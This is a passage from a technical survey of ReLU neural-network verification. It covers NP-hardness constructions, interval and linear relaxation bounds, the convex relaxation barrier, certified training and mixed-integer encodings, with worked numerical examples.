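However, the inputs can also take values between 0 and 1. With every variable at 1/2, each clause has s = 3/2 and counts as true, so every formula would look satisfiable. Katz and colleagues added a component to force each input close to 0 or 1, but Sälzer and Lange showed that it lets through every value from 0 to 1. Their replacement, |x − 1/2| − 1/2, takes two ReLUs and is zero only at 0 and 1. (Katz and colleagues repaired this half in a different way in a later version of their paper.)

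### The maximum-cut network

A simpler translation starts from the problem of finding the largest cut in a graph, which is NP-hard. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with edges joining some pairs of them. A cut divides the vertices into two groups, and its size is the number of edges between the groups.

Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, describes a network whose maximum output is the size of the largest cut. It has one input per vertex, each from 0 to 1, and two ReLUs per edge:

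g(x) = sum over all edges {i, j} of [ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) + ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ)] = sum over all edges of |xᵢ − xⱼ|.

If every input is 0 or 1, the inputs describe a cut, with the zeros in one group and the ones in the other. An edge adds 1 to the output if its ends are in different groups and 0 otherwise, so the output equals the size of the cut.

We still have to show that no fractional input does better. If we hold all inputs but one fixed, the output as a function of the remaining input is a sum of V-shaped functions and a constant. Such a sum is convex, which means its graph never rises above the straight line segment between two of its points, so its highest value on the interval from 0 to 1 is at one of the ends. We can move that input to the better end without lowering the output. After we have done this for each input in turn, every input is 0 or 1 and the output is at least as high as at the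 start.

The triangle, with three vertices and an edge between each pair, gives a network with 3 inputs and 6 ReLUs. From an arbitrary starting point, the moves are:

| Move | x₁, x₂, x₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5, 0.2, 0.9 | 1.4 |
| x₁ to 0 (moving it to 1 would give 1.6) | 0, 0.2, 0.9 | 1.8 |
| x₂ to 1 (moving it to 0 would give 1.8) | 0, 1, 0.9 | 2 |
| x₃ to 1 (moving it to 0 would also give 2) | 0, 1, 1 | 2 |

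The maximum output is 2. It can't reach 3 because two of the three vertices always share a group, and the edge between them adds nothing.

The moves always lead to a cut, but not always to the largest one. In a square with vertices 1 to 4 joined in a ring, the inputs (0, 0, 1, 1) give an output of 2, and changing any single input leaves it at 2. The maximum is 4, at (0, 1, 0, 1). A graph with 100 vertices has about 6 × 10²⁹ different cuts. A program that computed the exact output range of any ReLU network in polynomial time would also find the largest cut of any graph in polynomial time.

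This network's minimum is easy to find, because the output is never negative and is 0 when all inputs are equal. A loose upper bound is also easy to find. Each edge adds at most 1, so the output can't exceed the number of edges, which is 3 for the triangle. The only hard part is tightening such a bound to the true maximum.

### The clause network

Soltanalian's main construction starts from 3-SAT and uses four ReLUs for each clause. If a, b and c are the values of the clause's three literals, the clause adds

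(2/3) · [ReLU(a − 1/2) + ReLU(b − 1/2) + ReLU(c − 1/2)] − ReLU((a + b + c)/3 − 1/3)

to the output. With inputs of 0 and 1, a single clause gives these values:

| True literals | First three ReLUs add | Fourth ReLU subtracts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

A true clause adds exactly 1/3, however many of its literals are true, and a false clause adds 0. Fractional inputs give no advantage here either. For example, three literals at 1/2 give −1/6, and literals of 0.8, 0 and 0 give 0.2, both less than 1/3.

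For a whole formula, Soltanalian proves that rounding every input to the nearer of 0 and 1 never lowers the output. If an input is a distance δ from its nearest end, this costs the output δ/3 for every place where the variable occurs. The fractional value can win back at most δ/3 per occurrence, and only in clauses that are false after rounding, so it never comes out ahead. The maximum for a formula with m clauses is therefore

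maximum = (m − u)/3,

where u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false. For example, three variables allow eight different clauses that use all three. A formula with all eight always has exactly one false clause, so its network has a maximum of 7/3. Soltanalian also compared the identity with the results of an exact solver on 18 random formulas with 18 to 47 clauses, and the two agreed to about 14 decimal places.

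This identity extends a stronger hardness result to networks. Håstad's 2001 theorem on 3-SAT implies that it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas that some assignment satisfies completely from formulas in which every assignment leaves at least 10% of the clauses false, even when every formula is guaranteed to be one of these two kinds. Distinguishing the corresponding networks by their maximums is therefore also NP-hard. For 600 clauses, the network's maximum is 200 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 180 if it is of the other kind.

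### Random noise on the weights

One objection is that these networks are hard only because they have weights of exactly 2/3 and −1, which training would never produce. If so, adding a little random noise to every weight should make their maximum easy to find. Smoothed analysis tests this idea. It lets an adversary choose the problem, adds random noise to the problem's numbers, and averages the running time over the noise. Spielman and Teng used it in 2004 to explain why the simplex method for linear programming is fast in practice, although some problems make it exponentially slow.

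Soltanalian proves that noise does not help in the same way here. The starting weights lie between −1 and 1. Soltanalian adds independent Gaussian noise to each, with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005), then clips the results to between −2 and 2 and rounds them to a finite grid. If a sound and complete verifier's average running time on these noisy networks were polynomial for every starting network, randomised algorithms could solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, which is almost as implausible as ordinary algorithms doing so.

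The proof compares the noise with the gap between the two cases. With 600 clauses and a threshold of 190, the maximum is at least 10 away from the threshold in both cases. The noise changes the output by less than 6 on average, even at the input it affects most. Both numbers grow in proportion to the number of clauses, m, while chance fluctuations grow more slowly, so the probability that noise changes the answer is at most e^(−m/8). For 600 clauses this is about 3 × 10⁻³³. A gap of fixed size would not be enough, because the combined noise from all the weights would exceed it as m grew.

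A standard deviation of 0.0005 is small compared with the weights, but the theorem's constant is conservative. In numerical tests on networks made of 128 eight-clause blocks, the answer remained correct in 99.1% of cases when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.042. At 0.063, the noise consistently shifted the maximum in one direction, and the success rate no longer approached 100% as the networks grew.

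### Few layers or few inputs

The maximum-cut network has only one hidden layer, so limiting depth alone doesn't make the problem easy. Its weights are all −1, 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange prove more generally that the problem stays hard when weights and biases can take only three values, namely any one negative number, zero and any one positive number.

These constructions need many inputs, one for each vertex or variable, whereas a controller may have only five. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) study how difficulty depends on the number of inputs d and the number of layers ℓ, including the output layer. Their algorithm lists all activation regions. A first hidden layer of n neurons creates at most about nᵈ of them. Within each region, the values entering the next layer are linear in the network's inputs,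 so that layer splits the region into at most about nᵈ pieces. After ℓ − 1 hidden layers there are at most about n^((ℓ−1)d) regions, and a linear program finds the maximum in each.

If d and ℓ are fixed, this is polynomial in n, but the exponent can be very large. In the ACAS Xu networks, d is 5 and the 300 ReLUs form six hidden layers of 50. One such layer can divide a region into at most 2.4 million pieces, so six layers can produce at most about 2 × 10³⁸ regions. The actual number is probably far smaller, but the formula does not guarantee this.

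Froese and colleagues prove that, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, no algorithm can have a running time in which the number of inputs, d, affects only a separate factor, as in 2ᵈ · n³. This holds even for networks with one hidden layer. With ten inputs and 1,000 neurons, 2ᵈ · n³ would be about 10¹² steps, compared with 10³⁰ for nᵈ. The hypothesis states that 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables in the worst case. Under it, the exponent of n has to grow in proportion to d, so listing the regions is close to the best possible method.

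The proof uses a problem called multicoloured clique. Each vertex of a graph has one of k colours, and the task is to decide whether we can pick one vertex of each colour so that every two picked vertices share an edge. The network has one input per colour, and the input's value identifies a vertex. Each vertex has a number from a list such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 13, 21, in which no two pairs have the same sum. If two inputs sum to 12, for instance, they must represent the vertices numbered 4 and 8.

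The output is a sum of narrow spikes, each made of three ReLUs like the one added to the example network earlier. An input adds 1 if it equals the number of a vertex of its colour, and a pair of inputs adds 1 if their sum equals the sum of two vertices joined by an edge. Suppose the red vertices are 1 and 2, the green ones 4 and 8, and the blue ones 13 and 21. The inputs (2, 4, 13) add 3 for the vertices and another 3 if the edges 2–4, 2–13 and 4–13 all exist. So the maximum is 6 if the graph has a clique with one vertex of each colour. Otherwise it is at most 5, because the spikes are too narrow for an input between two vertices to make up for a missing edge. The network has one input per colour, however large the graph is.

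### Approximate answers and Lipschitz constants

Approximating the maximum, which might be enough for an engineer, is also NP-hard within any constant factor. Froese and others first published this result in 2025, and a later paper by Froese and colleagues proves it too and shows that restricting the number of inputs doesn't remove the difficulty. Subtracting 5 from the output of the three-colour network shows why approximation is hard. The maximum becomes 1 if the clique exists and at most 0 if it doesn't. Any method that always finds at least a thousandth of a positive maximum would return a positive number only if the clique exists, and so would solve the puzzle.

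This result depends on the constant added to the output. In the maximum-cut network, setting each input to 0 or 1 by a coin toss gives each edge an even chance of adding 1. The output then averages half the number of edges, which is at least half the maximum. Approximating the maximum within a factor of two is therefore easy for that network, and becomes hard only when the output includes a large negative constant.

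Dutta and colleagues define the range problem with an absolute tolerance δ instead, and this version is hard for the same networks. An upper bound within δ = 0.5 of the true maximum is at least 6 if the three-coloured clique exists and at most 5.5 if it doesn't. Multiplying the output weights by a thousand makes a tolerance of 500 just as hard to achieve.

The grid proofs of the previous section depend on a Lipschitz constant, so a fast way to compute the exact constant would be valuable, but this problem is hard too. According to Froese and colleagues, Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that it is NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and Euclidean distance. Froese and colleagues extend this result to other measures of distance.

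With two hidden layers, even approximating the Lipschitz constant within any factor is NP-hard. Passing the shifted clique network's output through one more ReLU gives a function that is zero everywhere if there is no clique and has a nonzero slope somewhere if there is one. Its Lipschitz constant is therefore 0 in the first case and positive in the second, and an approximation within any factor would distinguish the two. Multiplying out the weights still gives a valid upper limit on the slope, but that limit can be positive when the true constant is 0.

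### Narrow networks

Froese and colleagues also show that, with no limit on depth, verification can be NP-hard even for a network with a single input. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* that verification is NP-complete for networks with one input between 0 and 1 and four neurons in each hidden layer. With one neuron per layer, verification takes polynomial time, because the output either never falls or never rises as the input increases, so its extremes are at the two ends of the interval. The complexity for widths 2 and 3 remains open.

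A single input can encode a whole truth assignment as a base-4 fraction, with the digit 1 for a true variable and 3 for a false one. The assignment "true, false" becomes 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16. The network reads the first digit with a function that equals 1 up to x = 1/2, 8x − 3 between 1/2 and 3/4, and 3 from 3/4 onward. It then computes 4x minus that digit, which moves the next digit to the front. For 7/16, the first digit is 1, and 4 · 7/16 − 1 = 3/4. The next digit is 3, and 4 · 3/4 − 3 = 0.

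The digits 1 and 3 leave a gap between 1/2 and 3/4 in which the function that reads the first digit can rise continuously. Ordinary binary digits would not work, because the first digit jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1/2 and a ReLU network can't compute a jump.

The network scans all the digits once per clause, so its depth grows with the number of clauses times the number of variables. It uses one neuron's value as a flag, which it sets for each clause and clears when it finds a true literal. The final output is zero if every clause's flag was cleared. For the formula "(A or not B) and (not A or B)", the input 7/16 encodes A true and B false, and the output is 3/4 because the second clause fails. The input 5/16 encodes both as true, and the output is 0.

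This works at width 3 if the input is always a valid encoding. But a verifier has to consider every number from 0 to 1, and most of these are not valid encodings. With two variables, for example, only 5/16, 7/16, 13/16 and 15/16 are valid. Bournez and colleagues therefore add a component that folds the interval repeatedly and outputs an error signal, which is zero only very near the 2ⁿ valid encodings of n variables. Carrying this signal to the network's output takes a fourth neuron.

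### Rounded numbers and other activation functions

The one-input construction needs two binary digits of precision for every variable. A standard 64-bit number has 53 significant binary digits, enough for about 26 variables, and a computer can check all 67 million assignments of 26 variables directly. For one 32-bit input, a program could evaluate the network at every representable value between 0 and 1. There are about a billion such values, so evaluating them all would take 18 minutes at a million evaluations per second.

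Rounded arithmetic doesn't make the problem easy for networks with many inputs. The maximum-cut network has weights of −1, 0 and 1 and reaches its maximum at inputs of 0 and 1, all of which computers represent exactly. Fractional inputs may cause small rounding errors, but for any graph of realistic size these are far below 1, the gap between consecutive cut sizes. So the threshold question for the deployed network is still as hard as maximum cut.

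Replacing the ReLU doesn't help much either. Sälzer and Lange's certificate works for every activation function made of linear pieces if it records which piece is active instead of "on" or "off". For smooth functions such as tanh, exact questions can be harder than NP-complete problems. They involve equations with exponentials, and whether any algorithm can always answer them depends on unproved conjectures.

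Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) avoid this difficulty in *Iterated Narrow Networks* by allowing a tolerance δ. The verifier must answer "yes" if some output comes within δ of a target set and "no" if every output stays more than 2δ away. Either answer is acceptable in between. With this tolerance, verification is NP-complete for networks of width 6 with tanh, sigmoid, GELU and most other common activation functions.

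Verification is also hard when a width-4 ReLU network receives its own output as its next input, as in simplified models of a controller acting on a physical system. Deciding whether the outputs enter a target region within a given number of steps is NP-complete if every step counts toward the problem size. Without a limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, which means that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case.

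### Networks with fast exact algorithms

Some restrictions do make exact answers practical. In Sälzer and Lange's method the only exponential cost comes from the on/off patterns, so with a fixed number of ReLUs it runs in polynomial time. What matters here is the number of unstable neurons, those that are on for some inputs in the set and off for others, because the rest behave linearly throughout. Other classes are easy because of the shape of the function:

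| Network | What is easy | How |
|---|---|---|
| Few unstable neurons | Maximum and minimum | One linear program per on/off pattern, about a million for 20 unstable neurons |
| Output never falls when an input rises | Both extremes over a box | Evaluate the network with all inputs at their lower limits, then with all at their upper limits |
| Sum of small networks with separate inputs | Both extremes over a box | Solve each small network alone and add the results |
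| Input-convex network | Minimum | One linear program |

An input-convex network has no negative weights after its first layer, which makes its output a convex function of the inputs. The maximum-cut network is input-convex, so its minimum is easy to compute even though its maximum is NP-hard. Froese and colleagues show that some Lipschitz constants of input-convex networks are also easy to compute. Computing the largest rate of change for any single input takes two linear programs per input. Computing the Lipschitz constant in the maximum norm takes 2ᵈ linear programs for d inputs, which is 32 for five inputs but more than a million for twenty.

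### Worst cases and trained networks

Each of these hardness results concerns the worst networks of some class, and the proofs build those networks by hand so that every neuron encodes part of a puzzle. Training may rarely produce such networks. Soltanalian notes that the noise theorem doesn't predict how long a verifier takes on trained networks, and doesn't rule out fast algorithms for networks whose training leaves a comfortable margin. The theorem does rule out the optimistic idea that hard networks need such exact weights that any disturbance would make them easy, and it doesn't guarantee that a given trained network is easy.

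NP-hardness also describes how the work grows with network size, but it doesn't set a size at which networks become too hard to verify. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of the ACAS Xu networks in the same paper that argued for NP-completeness. Those networks have 2³⁰⁰ on/off patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, but the solver could ignore many of the ReLUs during its search.

Fast programs can still compute outer bounds. For example, the number of edges in the graph is an upper bound on the output of the maximum-cut network. But the theorems imply that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time program can make such bounds tight for every network. Experiments are needed to measure how loose the bounds are on the networks that engineers train.

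## Guaranteed bounds from intervals and linear relaxations

The usual way to compute an outer bound quickly is to replace each neuron with a relaxation, a simpler description that covers everything the neuron can do and possibly more. The largest output under these relaxations is a guaranteed upper limit for the real network. The bound is loose to the extent that the relaxations allow behaviour the real network can't produce.

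### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic computes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, one layer at a time. A positive weight multiplies both limits, and a negative weight multiplies them and swaps their order. Adding several terms means adding their lower limits and adding their upper limits. A ReLU never falls when its input rises, so it can be applied to each limit separately. On the example network, with x from 0 to 4, this gives:

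| Neuron | Value going in | Value coming out | Output weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) | [0, 4] | [0, 4] | 1 | [0, 4] |
| ReLU(x−1) | [−1, 3] | [0, 3] | −2 | [−6, 0] |
| ReLU(x−2) | [−2, 2] | [0, 2] | 3 | [0, 6] |
| ReLU(x−3) | [−3, 1] | [0, 1] | −4 | [−4, 0] |

The contributions add up to [−10, 10], the same poor bound that dropping terms gave earlier. An output of 10 requires the third neuron to be 2, which happens only at x = 4, and the second neuron to be 0, which happens only when x is at most 1. Interval arithmetic adds the contributions as if each neuron had its own x.

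The calculation takes little more work than evaluating the network twice, but the error can multiply with each layer. Suppose each layer has two neurons, one that adds the two values from the layer before and one that subtracts them, with biases large enough to keep every ReLU on. Two such layers turn inputs a and b into 2a and 2b plus constants, so the true ranges double in width every two layers. The computed intervals double in width at every layer, so after ten layers they are 32 times as wide as the true ranges.

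### The triangle relaxation

A tighter relaxation keeps the link between a neuron's output and its input. Let z be the value going into an unstable neuron, with limits l < 0 < u, and let a be the value coming out. The graph of the ReLU runs flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then diagonally up to (u, u). The smallest convex region that contains this graph is the triangle with those three corners, and three inequalities describe it:

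a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The last one is the chord, the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Stable neurons need no relaxation because they are linear over the whole input set.

In the example network, the first neuron is stable and outputs x. The chords of the other three are

- 3(x − 1 + 1)/4 = 0.75x for ReLU(x−1), with l = −1 and u = 3;
- 2(x − 2 + 2)/4 = 0.5x for ReLU(x−2), with l = −2 and u = 2;
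- 1(x − 3 + 3)/4 = 0.25x for ReLU(x−3), with l = −3 and u = 1.

For the highest output, the third neuron has a positive weight and should be as high as its triangle allows. The second and fourth have negative weights and should be as low as possible. This gives

x − 2 max(0, x−1) + 3 · 0.5x − 4 max(0, x−3),

which equals 0, 2.5, 3.5 and 0 at x = 0, 1, 3 and 4 and is linear in between. The upper bound is therefore 3.5. For the lowest output the choices are reversed:

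x − 2 · 0.75x + 3 max(0, x−2) − 4 · 0.25x = −1.5x + 3 max(0, x−2).

This is lowest at x = 2, where it equals −3. The outer bound is [−3, 3.5], about a third as wide as the one from interval arithmetic. The remaining error in the upper bound comes only from the third neuron, which outputs 1 at x = 3 but can reach 1.5 under its triangle relaxation. Multiplying that extra 0.5 by the neuron's weight of 3 gives the 1.5 difference between 3.5 and the true maximum of 2.

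For a larger network, linear programming software finds the extremes, using variables for the neurons' values and three inequalities for each unstable neuron. But each triangle depends on its neuron's limits l and u, and finding the best limits in deeper layers requires solving two more linear programs per neuron.

### Linear bound propagation

Linear bound propagation avoids most of that work by keeping only one upper line and one lower line for each neuron. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, derive a version called Fast-Lin. An upper bound on the output takes four steps:

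1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer.
2. Replace each neuron that has a positive weight with its upper line, and each neuron that has a negative weight with its lower line.
3. Collect the terms into one linear formula in the values of the layer before, and repeat until only the network's inputs remain.
4. Set each input to its upper limit if its coefficient is positive, and to its lower limit if it is negative.

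The program first uses the same steps to bound every hidden neuron, starting with the first layer. The bounds are much tighter than those from interval arithmetic because collecting terms lets contributions from the same input cancel. In the ten-layer network of sums and differences, the bounds are exact.

The upper line is the chord. The lower line can be any line αz with α between 0 and 1, and the choice affects the result. Fast-Lin makes it parallel to the chord. On the example network the upper bound is then

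x − 2 · 0.75(x−1) + 3 · 0.5x − 4 · 0.25(x−3) = 4.5,

because the terms in x cancel completely. CROWN and DeepPoly, two closely related methods, use a different rule, which Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020) describe in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*. They set α to 0 if |l| is at least u and to 1 otherwise, which leaves the smallest area between the two lines. A third option is to search for the best slopes. With α = 1 for the second neuron and α = 1/8 for the fourth, the upper bound on the example network is 3.5 for every x, the same as the linear program's.

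| Method | Outer bound on the example network |
|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | [−10, 10] |
| CROWN and DeepPoly rule | [−6, 4] |
| Fast-Lin rule | [−3, 4.5] |
| Best slopes for each bound | [−3, 3.5] |
| Linear program with triangles | [−3, 3.5] |
| True range | [0, 2] |

Neither fixed rule gives the tighter limit at both ends, but a program can run both and keep the tighter limit at each end, which here gives [−3, 4]. The verifier α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent on graphics processors, according to its description in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The search can safely stop early because every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound.

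Weng and colleagues computed how far an input can change with a guarantee that a classifier's answer stays the same. On larger networks, the distances they computed were usually within about 10% of those from linear programming and took 33 to 14,000 times less time to compute. On networks small enough for the exact solver Reluplex, the true distance was two to three times the distance their method could guarantee.

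### Zonotopes and star sets

Other tools represent the values a layer can reach as a geometric shape. A zonotope is the set of points c + e₁g₁ + … + eₖgₖ, where c is a fixed centre, the g's are fixed vectors, and each coefficient e varies independently between −1 and 1. Linear layers turn one zonotope into another without error. At an unstable ReLU, the tool replaces the triangle with the strip between two parallel lines and adds a coefficient for the position within the strip. The third neuron of the example network becomes 0.5x − 0.5 + 0.5e, and the final bound is [−3, 4.5], as with Fast-Lin. A star set also has a centre and vectors, but any linear inequalities can constrain its coefficients jointly. It can therefore represent the triangle itself, although finding the tightest bounds then requires linear programming. Of the tools Kaulen and colleagues describe, CORA and PyRAT use zonotopes,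 while nnenum and NNV use star sets.

### Merging neurons

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal shrink the network before bounding its output. They merge groups of neurons within a layer and give each connection in the smaller network an interval of possible weights. To get this interval, they take the smallest and largest of the original weights and multiply both by the number of neurons merged at the connection's starting end. Without the multiplication, the bound can be wrong. For example, if two neurons each output 1 and feed the next layer with weight 1, they contribute 2 in total. A merged neuron that outputs 1 would contribute only 1 with the same weight, so it needs a weight of 2.

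Merging the second and fourth neurons of the example network gives one neuron with a bias anywhere from −3 to −1 and an output weight anywhere from −8 to −4. The exact range of the smaller network is [−14, 6], which contains the true range but is looser than the triangle bound at both ends. Merging is meant for networks too large to solve directly. In a test on an ACAS Xu network, the exact solver Gurobi never finished on the full network but finished on merged versions. Keeping more neurons gave tighter upper bounds but took longer. With the coarsest merging, the upper bound varied by a factor of two between random groupings of neurons.

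### Deeper networks and larger input sets

Linear relaxations also loosen with depth, though for a different reason from interval arithmetic. Suppose we feed the example network's output into one more neuron, ReLU(f(x) − 2). This neuron is always off, because f never exceeds 2. But the triangle bound on f is 3.5, so the program must treat the neuron as unstable, with an output of up to 1.5. If the next layer multiplies that by 10, the error becomes 15. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, list this accumulation as one source of looseness. Another is that the limits l and u are computed separately for each neuron, although the inputs to a layer's neurons may rise and fall together.

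A larger input set makes more neurons unstable and also makes each triangle taller. For a neuron with limits −w and w, the chord is w/2 above the ReLU at z = 0, so doubling the limits doubles the possible error. On inputs from 2.4 to 2.6, the example network has no unstable neurons and the linear program returns the exact range, [0.8, 1.2]. (Interval arithmetic still gives [0.4, 1.6].)

Salman and colleagues' results show the same effect on a classifier of handwritten digits with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. They let every pixel value, scaled from 0 to 1, change by up to ε, and bounded the robust error, which is the share of test images that the network misclassifies under some allowed change. A gradient search gives a lower bound, and a relaxation gives an upper bound by counting every image it can't prove safe.

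| ε | Found by search | Upper limit, best linear program | Upper limit, propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10.06% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| 0.03 | 20.37% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| 0.05 | 53.37% | 97.95% | 99.39% |

### The convex relaxation barrier

The limits in the middle column of that table are the best that a large class of methods can achieve. Salman and colleagues prove that no method that relaxes each ReLU separately, as a function of its own input z, can beat the linear program that uses a triangle for every unstable neuron and the tightest limits l and u that such programs can provide. They call this the convex relaxation barrier. It applies to Fast-Lin, CROWN, DeepPoly, zonotope methods of the kind above, and methods that solve the problem in its dual form.

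Computing this optimum took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines, and the improvement over fast propagation was modest. At ε = 0.02, an exact solver given an hour per problem placed the true robust error between 10.16% and 13.48%. Most of the gap up to 26.41% therefore comes from the relaxation itself, and very little comes from a weak search.

They also compared the largest ε each method could prove safe with the smallest ε at which a gradient search found an error. On ten digit images, the ε found by the search was 1.5 to 5 times the proven one, both for networks trained normally and for those trained on adversarial examples. On ten images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the ratio was 1.5 to 2. These samples are small, but the pattern matches the results on the full digit test set.

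### Constraints that pass the barrier

A network that computes the larger of two inputs shows what the triangle leaves out. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, use

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs from 0 to 1.

The ReLU's input runs from −1 to 1, so its chord is 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.5. This gives the output an upper bound of 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5, which reaches 1.5 at (1, 1), although the true maximum is 1. Since x₁ and x₂ never exceed 1, the ReLU never exceeds 1 − x₂. Adding that inequality lowers the output's bound to x₂ + (1 − x₂) = 1, the true maximum. The triangle relaxation can't include the inequality because it uses only the difference x₁ − x₂, not x₂ itself.

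Tjandraatmadja and colleagues work out all such inequalities for a single neuron. There can be exponentially many, but a program can find the one that a given solution violates most in time proportional to the number of inputs, and add only those that help. They tested this on a digit classifier with 200 neurons per layer, using the first 1,000 test images minus those it misclassified:

| Method | Images proved safe | Seconds per image |
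|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 259 | 5.6 |
| Linear program with triangles | 307 | 2,825 |
| Propagation with the new inequalities | 392 | 57 |
| Linear program with the new inequalities | 528 | 3,451 |

The improved propagation method proved more images safe than the triangle program did, in a fiftieth of the time. A gradient search found no error on 911 of the images, so the best method in the table may have left up to 383 safe images unproved.

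Multi-neuron relaxations constrain several neurons' outputs together, but the computation they require grows quickly with the number of neurons in each group. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) compute joint constraints only for a few neurons whose separate bounds seem most harmful. With this addition, the verifier Marabou solved 49% more problems on digit classifiers, in 17% less time.

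Cutting planes are extra inequalities that remove part of the relaxed set without removing anything the real network can do. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, extract them from partial proofs. If the verifier has shown that no violation exists when neurons 1 and 3 are both off, then every violation must have at least one of them on. With s = 1 for "on" and s = 0 for "off", this becomes s₁ + s₃ ≥ 1, and the verifier can use it in the rest of the proof. On one CIFAR-10 classifier, this raised the share of images proved safe from 49% with earlier cutting planes to 54.5%, where a gradient search put the ceiling at 65%. On two benchmarks with networks of 14 to 32 million parameters, the gains were smaller, from 119 to 125 problems and from 135 to 140. (All these figures include splitting neurons into cases.)

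Recent work has improved bounds most for input sets that are balls rather than boxes. A Euclidean ball limits the total change across all inputs, and a box around it adds corners that are √n times as far from the centre, or 28 times for an image of 784 pixels. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the ball's shape through the layers by using a bound from semidefinite programming, a kind of convex optimisation that captures relations between neurons but is too slow for large networks. The resulting bound can be up to √n times tighter than bounds computed for each neuron separately, and the method has been run on networks with up to 65,000 neurons.

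However, SDP-CROWN encloses each layer's values in an ellipsoid aligned with the axes, which works well mainly for networks trained to have a small Lipschitz constant. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, also keep the tilted shape that a layer's weights produce. On five image classifiers without such training, they report that verified accuracy improved by 17% to 57.5% over earlier methods. These results are for Euclidean balls, so they are weak evidence about a controller whose inputs vary over a box.

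None of these additions makes convex relaxation exact for every network. Mao and colleagues prove that even the tightest joint relaxation of each layer can have an arbitrarily large error, and that the same holds for relaxations that span several layers but not the whole network. In their example, two hidden neurons can output (u₁, u₂) = (2, 0) or (0, 2) but never (1, 1). Any convex set that contains the first two points also contains their midpoint, (1, 1). If the next layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, the true minimum is 1, but the relaxation allows 0. Multiplying the output weights by 1,000 raises this error from 1 to 1,000.

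### Training a network for tight bounds

Engineers can also train the network so that a simple bound is nearly exact, instead of improving the bound. This training reduces the worst error that a relaxation allows in a region around each example, rather than only the error at the example itself, and so pushes the weights towards values that make the relaxation tight. Salman and colleagues trained digit classifiers this way, using Wong and Kolter's propagation method, and compared them with networks trained on adversarial examples. All the networks below have two hidden layers of 100 neurons.

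| Training | ε | Ordinary test error | Robust error by exact solver | Upper limit by propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | 0.1 | 3.33% | 16.25% to 34.37% | 71.34% |
| Tight bounds | 0.1 | 4.09% | 14.45% | 18.32% |
| Tight bounds | 0.2 | 15.72% | 36.33% | 41.67% |
| Tight bounds | 0.3 | 39.22% | 59.85% | 66.85% |
| Tight bounds | 0.4 | 67.97% | 83.17% | 87.89% |

At ε = 0.1, training for tight bounds seems worthwhile. The ordinary test error rises by less than one percentage point over adversarial training, or about two points over the 2.05% of ordinary training, and the provable limit falls from 71% to 18%. The exact solver also finished within its one-hour limit per problem on the networks trained for tight bounds, but often ran out of time on the others. Networks trained for larger changes lose far more accuracy, and at ε = 0.4 the network misclassifies two thirds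 of unaltered digits. Some of this loss probably comes from requiring robustness to such large changes, rather than from training for tight bounds, but the comparison includes no adversarially trained networks at those values of ε to separate the two causes.

Training doesn't always require tight final bounds. Salman and colleagues cite 2018 work by Gowal and others, who trained with plain interval arithmetic and, after careful tuning, reached the best verified accuracy of the time. But training can't remove all the looseness that comes from bounding each ReLU with a separate triangle. Mao and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Baader and others that these triangles can't give exact bounds for any ReLU network that computes the larger of two inputs between 0 and 1.

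## Exact computation and what it costs in experiments

Exact methods treat a neuron's on and off states as separate cases instead of covering both with one relaxation, so they find the true maximum once they have solved or ruled out every case. Each added neuron can double the number of cases, and exact solvers differ mainly in how many they skip.

### One ReLU as four inequalities

Mixed-integer linear programming is linear programming in which some variables must be whole numbers. Commercial solvers such as Gurobi handle it well, so one exact method is to write the network in that form. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give an encoding for a single ReLU. Let z be the value going in, with limits l < 0 < u, and let a be the value coming out. A new variable s is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off, and

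a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u·s, a ≤ z − l(1 − s).

If s = 1, the second and fourth inequalities give a = z. If s = 0, the first and third give a = 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. Stable neurons need no switch, so these inequalities for every unstable neuron, together with the linear equations between layers, describe the network exactly. A solver that maximises the output under these constraints returns the true maximum and an input that attains it.

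Many papers, including the one by Dutta and colleagues, replace both u and −l with one large constant M, which must be at least as large as both. If we set M = 1 for the second neuron of the example network, whose input reaches 3, the inequalities exclude every x above 2, and the solver returns a maximum of 1 instead of 2.

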